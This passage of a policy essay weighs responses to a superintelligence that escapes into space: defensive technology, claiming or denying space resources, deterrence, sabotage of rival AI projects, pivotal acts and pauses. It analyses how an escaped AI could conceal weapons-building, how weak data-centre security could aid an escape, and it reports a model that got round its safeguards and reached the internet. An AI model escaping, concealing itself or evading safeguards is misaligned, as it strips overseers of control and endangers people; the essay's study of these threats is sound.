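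Like Barten, Buterin thinks defenders have to invent things ahead of the attacker. But Barten wants defensive superintelligence in the hands of bodies willing to weaponise science, while Buterin wants thousands of separate groups to build filters, vaccines and secure software. Buterin's approach does better by v − pw, because its products have a low w, and their makers can share them freely.

Time is the main difficulty. The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said his plan would work if powerful AI were 50 years away, but superintelligence might arrive in about six. He has since argued that fast AI would speed up the defenders too. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, AI covers the countryside with factories by 2030 and then kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI could build all that, the second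 strongest could put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

Kokotajlo fears that a defending AI six months behind would lose, perhaps to a strategy it hadn't thought of. Tom Davidson answered that a six-month lag seems tolerable, because building physical infrastructure takes years. His reply works best for attackers who need factories. A biological attacker needs very little infrastructure, while the defenders have to refit millions of buildings, so in biology slow construction mostly hurts the defence.

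The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that anyone would build the defences in time even if they could. He asked why no AI already existed to talk people out of the delusions that other AI had encouraged. He also pointed out that even after Covid, governments didn't shut down gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous to study them. The missing half-masks are evidence for his view, since they need no new science and would cost very little compared with a defence budget.

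*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises the problem that d/acc depends on people continuing to build only technologies that meet its criteria, perhaps for centuries after its founders have died, whatever the incentives are by then. Barten's requirement has no end date either, because there may always be something left to invent.

Abram Demski, another commenter on Buterin's essay, made the objection that applies most directly to Barten's argument. A misaligned superintelligence, he wrote, would probably choose a better way of killing people than any that humans can foresee. Physical constraints answer part of this objection, because even an unforeseen pathogen has to enter the body. They don't help if the unforeseen weapon isn't a pathogen. To cover that case, defenders would need constraints that apply to all weapons. The only obvious one is that a weapon has to reach its victims, which is far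 too general to design a defence around.

Buterin's standard for defence is easier to meet than Barten's. He thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position, since it would have a lot to lose. He may well be right about such an AI, but the same risk wouldn't deter the few people Bostrom worries about, who want destruction whatever happens to them, or an AI that expected its developers to delete it.

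### Inventing weapons in order to defend

Barten's phrase "invent and weaponize" describes a policy that governments have tried. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get one first. Many of the scientists had justified their work this way, but they carried on after Germany's defeat. Four years after the war, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, built with the help of spies. Without them, it would have needed only another year or two, according to a history that Bostrom cites. The American project had also shown everyone that a bomb was possible. At the peak of the Cold War, the world had 70,000 nuclear warheads.

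Secrecy is a poor safeguard, as Szilard found before the Second World War, when he wanted his colleagues to stop publishing research on chain reactions. He had little chance of persuading them without explaining why, but explaining spread the dangerous idea. A government that tells its defensive AI to search for black balls would face the same dilemma whenever it wanted other countries to prepare.

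In biology, a laboratory that makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to prepare for it could release it by accident. Buterin mentions that government-funded gain-of-function research may have been the source of Covid, though the virus's origin remains disputed. In the formula, the harm from such an accident counts against the research even if no attacker ever sees the work.

The physical defences largely avoid this problem, because engineers can test a mask or a filter with harmless particles instead of the pathogen. But before anyone could make a vaccine against a particular engineered disease, somebody would have to design the disease. Bostrom advises against working on biological weapons at all, and urges caution about speeding up tools that would make them easier to build. A defensive AI that followed Barten's wording literally would have to ignore that advice, and attackers would have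 good reason to steal its collection of designs.

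## Which policies would meet the threat, and what does each cost?

Barten's *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* lists three possible responses, which are a pause, a pivotal act, and giving defensive AI to organisations that will occupy space. Defenders could also try to keep attackers away from unmobilised resources, or deter them from using what they build. Each of these five responses makes a different premise of Barten's argument false.

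| Response | Premise it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claim resources first | Defenders leave space alone | Rivals' fear, and great power for the defender |
| Deny access | The attacker escapes and builds undisturbed | Constant surveillance, and firing on suspicion |
| Deter | Defenders have to beat the weapon | A permanent risk of war |
| Pivotal act | Several actors hold superintelligence | One actor gains power over the rest |
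| Pause | Anyone holds superintelligence | Lost benefits, and enforcement everywhere |

### Claiming resources first

The Outer Space Treaty would constrain defenders who settled space themselves. It has been in force since October 1967, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. Article II bars states from making any part of space their own by claiming, using or occupying it.

But a state still owns whatever it launches into space or builds there, so it could cover an asteroid with its machines without owning the rock. It couldn't lawfully keep other states out, because all states have free access to every part of a celestial body. An escaped AI isn't a state, so it has no such right. The treaty therefore seems to allow defenders to keep Barten's attacker off an asteroid, as long as they leave it open to other states.

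The rules on weapons are stricter. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from space, including orbit. It also bans military bases, fortifications and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Defenders would violate the treaty if they kept nuclear bombs in deep space to break up an asteroid or built a laser fortress on the Moon. A laser floating in open space might be legal, but only if other states accepted that it was not a weapon of mass destruction, even though it could burn a city.

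Any state can leave the treaty after a year's notice. If the attacker's industry doubled every year, it would double once while the defenders waited to leave. If it doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times as large by the end of the year.

Rival governments would probably be a bigger obstacle than the law. When the cost-exchange ratio k is 1, defenders need half of all the resources within reach, and a force that could beat anything built from the other half could also conquer every other country. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. The United States would presumably look even more dangerous if it were also filling the solar system with machines.

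The United States could promise not to misuse its position, but once it had a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could hold it to the promise. Delaney suggests writing the promise into the AI. The AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a new AI that lacked the same rule. He doubts the government would accept such a strict limit on itself. American citizens would need similar protection from whoever commanded the defensive AI, since a force built to beat every possible attacker could easily put down a revolt.

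Dividing the resources among many owners would frighten people less than letting one owner hold them all. Governments could distribute tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space before anyone reached them. If thousands of owners guarded their shares well, they could keep the resources from an attacker as effectively as a single owner could. However, states would probably have to amend the Outer Space Treaty first, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

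### Denying access

Defenders could try to stop an attacker from reaching space, or from finishing a weapon there, instead of filling space themselves. The Outer Space Treaty gives them a few tools for this. Every state has to authorise and supervise its companies' activities in space, and is liable for damage caused by objects launched from its territory. States also agree to tell others what they are doing in space, as far as is practicable, and to consider requests to observe their spacecraft in flight.

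These tools are weak against anyone who wants to hide. The treaty lets states visit each other's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but they have to give reasonable notice. It doesn't let them inspect satellites, or look inside a rocket before launch.

Monitoring rocket launches would work best while space is nearly empty, because an attacker would have to send up its own machinery. Once companies have data centres or mining robots in space, an escaped AI could copy itself to them by radio. Claiming resources in space therefore makes it harder to deny them to an attacker, unless whoever builds there also secures their computers very well.

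How long an attacker could stay hidden depends on what it used AI for. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025 that a country might make a breakthrough unnoticed if it used AI to analyse intelligence it already collected. Filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile shield, however, would involve physical changes that its rivals could see.

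Even large projects can have a cover story. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale imagines a state disguising orbiting nuclear weapons as a data centre in space. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare a first strike that could disarm its enemies. If it prepared in secret, a single successful spy could ruin the plan. An escaped AI would have fewer people who could betray it, but it would also lack a government to provide a cover story for its rocket launches.

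Barten's giant laser would be harder to disguise. The finished swarm of collectors would weigh 6.4 billion tonnes, as calculated earlier. At a million tonnes, it would already cover 100,000 square kilometres, the area of a disc 360 kilometres wide, and only a handful of asteroids are larger than that. If astronomers first noticed the swarm then, it would still need between 12 and 13 doublings to reach full size. Defenders would have more than 12 years if it doubled every year, about a year if it doubled every month, and 88 days if it doubled every week. A projectile from Earth would take about 88 days to arrive.

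The defenders would have to decide sooner than that. With monthly doubling, the thousand lasers described earlier would have to start firing before the swarm reached 6% of its final size, between eight and nine months after astronomers noticed it. If the swarm belonged to a rival state, that state could call it a power station and demand consultations under the treaty while the swarm kept growing. An attacker could also delay discovery by building inside asteroids and spreading out its collectors last, although its machines would need another source of power until then.

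Denial works much less well against cheap weapons. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, an essay on whether a pivotal act is necessary, argues that the more a weapon costs to develop, the easier a ban on it is to enforce. Nuclear weapons require scarce uranium and complicated industry, which is why only about nine countries have them. Inspectors could look for a city-sized factory, but would have little hope of finding every laboratory that could make a pathogen.

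### Deterring an attacker

Barten assumes that defenders must be able to beat the attacker's weapon. Nuclear powers can't stop each other's missiles, but they can retaliate with a devastating nuclear attack, which strategists call a second strike. In the Rodriguez interview, Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little power over Russia on matters Russia considers vital. In such disputes, wealth matters less than how much each side cares and how much risk it will accept.

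A poor country can manage this because only a few of its weapons need to survive. Suppose it has ten missile submarines at sea, and a richer enemy has a 95% chance of sinking each one. The enemy's chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A single survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. To be 99% sure of sinking all ten, the enemy would need a 99.9% chance against each. These figures assume that the fate of each submarine is independent, so they would not hold if a discovery made the whole ocean transparent.

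AI might produce such a discovery. Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleague Nikita Lalwani described three ways to remove a rival's second strike: destroy all its weapons at once, cut the communications that would launch them, or shoot down whatever it fires. They expect all three to remain very difficult. Seawater blocks radar, modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide, and a defender can add decoys or drive its mobile missile launchers faster. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real target. Cyberattacks may be the most plausible route, because leaders in a bunker 700 metres underground still depend on networks to give orders.

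Pimpale is less reassured, arguing that most nuclear weapons are in known places in peacetime, so an attacker who struck without warning would have to find only a few submarines. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in less than 10 minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least 15 to understand the attack and order a response. The attacker would use thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit to shoot down any surviving missiles the victim launched.

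The plan depends on AI making those satellites much cheaper and on a nearly perfect first strike. The Congressional Budget Office's design needs 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles. At that ratio, 100,000 satellites could engage only about 130 missiles fired at the same time. Pimpale also leaves politics out of the analysis, though a leader would have to risk the country by trusting that a machine had found every weapon.

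Both sides accept that a sudden lead in AI could leave a rival exposed for a time, but they differ over how quickly the rival could recover. Pimpale expects an attacker with better AI to overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender can produce new ones. Winter-Levy replies that many countermeasures don't require advanced technology, so a country behind in AI can still use them. If he is right, second-strike forces could protect states from each other long after superintelligence arrives.

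They would do much less against Barten's escaped AI. Suppose an attacker would gain G from attacking and would lose C if the defenders retaliated, which they would manage with probability q. It holds back if

qC > G.

For a country, C includes its cities and most of its people, so even a small q is enough to deter it. An AI in space has no population and would lose only the machines that the defenders could reach. If it had copies elsewhere, C might be close to zero, and then even certain retaliation wouldn't deter it.

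Defenders might instead threaten what the AI wants to achieve. The forum thread *Mutual assured destruction used against AGI* proposes stationing astronauts on an asteroid, who would release self-replicating machines on Earth to spoil the AI's plans if the planet's lights went out. One commenter replied that the AI could keep the lights on, and another that an AI able to threaten everyone could probably defeat the mechanism too. The threat would be even weaker against an AI that had already moved its industry into space. Retaliation would have to reach that industry, so defenders would need the weapons in space that their controllers had refused to build.

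Deterrence is more useful against an AI's owner. A government that considered lending its AI to terrorists, or letting it build a weapon in orbit, would still have cities that others could strike in retaliation.

### Sabotaging a rival's project

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a form of deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025. States would threaten a rival's AI project instead of its cities. If a government saw a rival racing towards superintelligence, it would launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres and might eventually bomb them. Since every state would expect this, none would gain by racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will behave this way by default, and that it is also the safest feasible path.

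Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work if the United States is ahead and China wants to stop it. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. They are one analyst's guesses, and raising or lowering all three by ten points would change the result to 39% or 15%.

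Delaney lists the main objections, without endorsing them all. One is that AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear explosion is a single event, so a country could race in steps each too small to provoke an attack. He answers that uncertainty can deter too. NATO has no exact rule for when it will shoot down a Russian drone, and Russia is more careful as a result. A more serious objection is that China might fear retaliation too much to bomb targets on American soil, especially if it thought it could soon copy whatever the Americans built.

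Sabotage might also fail, because the United States could move its data centres underground or train AI across many sites at once. Delaney thinks this would take so much time and money that China might catch up anyway, since today's AI chips are concentrated in a few places that are fairly easy to attack. Even if both countries agreed to slow down, each would worry that the other was continuing in secret. The arrangement could last for decades only if they had a reliable way to check on each other.

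MAIM could keep a state from building the superintelligence that later escapes, but once an AI had left for space, there would be no data centre to bomb. MAIM also conflicts with claiming resources, because a rival prepared to sabotage a data centre would surely sabotage a fleet meant to occupy the solar system. People who favour MAIM might also want data centres to have less than the best cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening inside and attack without using missiles. The same weaknesses would help a terrorist group steal an AI, or help an AI escape.

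### A pivotal act

A pivotal act would end the multipolar world before any attacker appeared. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that such an act is necessary only if attackers can cheaply or quietly develop a weapon that favours either attack over defence or intelligence over material strength.

To explain the last of these, the essay imagines two AIs, one smarter than the other, fighting with fleets of drones. If the less intelligent AI could compensate with a few extra drones, humanity's greater wealth would protect it for a while. If it needed vastly more drones, a slightly smarter newcomer could beat everyone.

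The essay argues that a suitable weapon is likely because, as in the single domain theorem, the attacker can choose the one kind of conflict that suits it. Each generation of AI would also discover new technologies, so a defensive advantage might last only a few months. One reader objected that by this reasoning Russia should easily have crushed Ukraine, since it too could choose its weapons. The author was unsure how to answer, but suggested that countries usually want to conquer rather than annihilate each other, which might not be true of AIs.

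Barten's space weapons don't fit this case for a pivotal act, since they are expensive and hard to hide. The essay's reasoning implies that the world has some chance of enforcing a ban on such weapons. The case is much stronger for something like an engineered pathogen.

The main objection to a pivotal act is that it is itself a seizure of power. Whoever destroyed everyone else's AI would decide what other people were allowed to build, and nobody would be able to resist. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, discusses an "AI Leviathan", a single AI or AI-assisted agency with the power to keep everyone safe. Such a Leviathan could arise from a pivotal act or by agreement. The group warns that mistakes in the Leviathan's design could leave humanity in a permanent dystopia.

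People had a similar argument about the atomic bomb. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States could use its temporary monopoly to make every country outside its close alliance disarm. If that took "one or two wars", he thought they would be brief. Albert Einstein rejected preventive war. He expected victory to require a huge invasion of Europe and Asia, leave Western Europe in ruins, and force the winners to police the Soviet Union for generations.

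The United States didn't try Russell's plan while it had a nuclear monopoly. Winter-Levy says its leaders didn't believe the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and didn't want to start another war. The first holder of superintelligence might also decline to use its advantage, especially if it were an elected government. But superintelligence might be able to disable computer chips without killing anyone, which would weaken Einstein's objection but not the one about power.

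A pivotal act would also be difficult in practice. Yudkowsky thinks an AI able to destroy all the world's GPUs would be very hard to align, because it could also build extremely dangerous technology. If other governments learned that somebody was preparing a pivotal act, they would have the same reasons to attack as in Delaney's account of MAIM, but less time to do so.

### A pause

If a pause stopped everyone from building superintelligence, there would be neither an attacker nor a defender. No superintelligence could escape into space, so Barten's requirement would not apply. But while the pause lasted, people would go without any good superintelligence might have done.

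Convergence Analysis thinks a lasting moratorium would take unprecedented cooperation between countries and tight control of computing power. It compares the task with limiting nuclear weapons. A bomb has one use, while powerful AI could also cure diseases and make people rich, so countries would lose more by giving it up. Thieves can also copy a finished AI, which they can't do with uranium. But a government that builds powerful AI has to worry that the AI will take over, which was not a worry with bombs, so each country has an extra reason to stop for its own safety.

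Enforcement would also get harder with time. Suppose small-scale research continued during the pause, and the computing power needed to train a given AI halved every year. After ten years, a secret project would need only about a thousandth as much, and inspectors would have to find far smaller data centres. Convergence Analysis wants any solution to have an expected life of hundreds or thousands of years. If the yearly risk of collapse stayed constant, even a moratorium with an expected life of 1,000 years would have nearly a 10% chance of collapsing in its first century.

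At the end of 2026, the leading companies want to slow down but haven't stopped. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). The delay is at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

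These measures allow time for security work that helps keep AI from escaping, but they are much smaller than the pause Barten has in mind. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%. Anthropic has not stopped its smaller experiments, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says only a law can make every company comply. He wants Congress to require outside audits, limit how fast AI improves itself, and let a regulator ban models that are too dangerous.

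OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. They would measure intelligence partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki admits that laboratories calculate this differently, so their results are hard to compare. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese edition of its article on the proposal, points out that Altman and Brockman don't explain what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

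A limit that bound only obedient companies would make Barten's problem worse, because a criminal group or an unfriendly government could exceed it while defensive AI could not. OpenAI has a similar commercial worry, that careful companies will lose to reckless ones. Companies can't easily solve this among themselves, because an agreement between competitors to slow down may break antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

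Political support is uncertain. President Trump responded sceptically when Amodei and Altman first called for a slower pace in September. Jensen Huang also disagrees with them; his company, the chipmaker Nvidia, would sell fewer chips if laboratories trained fewer models. Critics accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect it from competitors. Even if America passed a law, other countries would still need persuading, and one expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

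### Technology or statecraft

The Course Correct argues that people who want to prevent catastrophe put too much faith in defensive technology and too little in political institutions. Its essay on the offence-defence balance holds that "peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation".

Part of the argument is that each rival can attack or defend, so two balances matter. Suppose one country must spend three times as much to attack its neighbour as the neighbour spends on defence, while the neighbour can attack for a sixth of what the first country spends on defence. The product of the two ratios is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. Because this is below one, both countries do better by attacking than by defending. Even if the first country improved its defences considerably, this could still be true. If the two countries became allies instead, the ratios would matter much less.

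Alliances also change how much Barten's defenders need. Suppose five powers each hold 12 of the 100 units of resources within reach, and k is 1. A power that trusted nobody would have 12 units against a possible 88. If all five trusted each other, their combined 60 units would be more than enough against the remaining 40, without any of them mobilising more. Delaney also sees room for a bargain between the United States and China, because a China frightened enough to attack American data centres would probably also accept limits on its own AI if the Americans slowed down.

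Diplomacy works less well on an AI that has already escaped, since it may want nothing that people could offer. The Course Correct accepts that its lessons from conflicts between states don't entirely carry over to AI and biotechnology. But before an escape, governments would have to agree on questions such as who searches for a missing AI and who may fire at a suspicious object registered to another country. They don't even have a clear duty to warn each other. The Outer Space Treaty obliges states to report at once anything they discover in space that could endanger astronauts, but has no equivalent rule for dangers to people on Earth.
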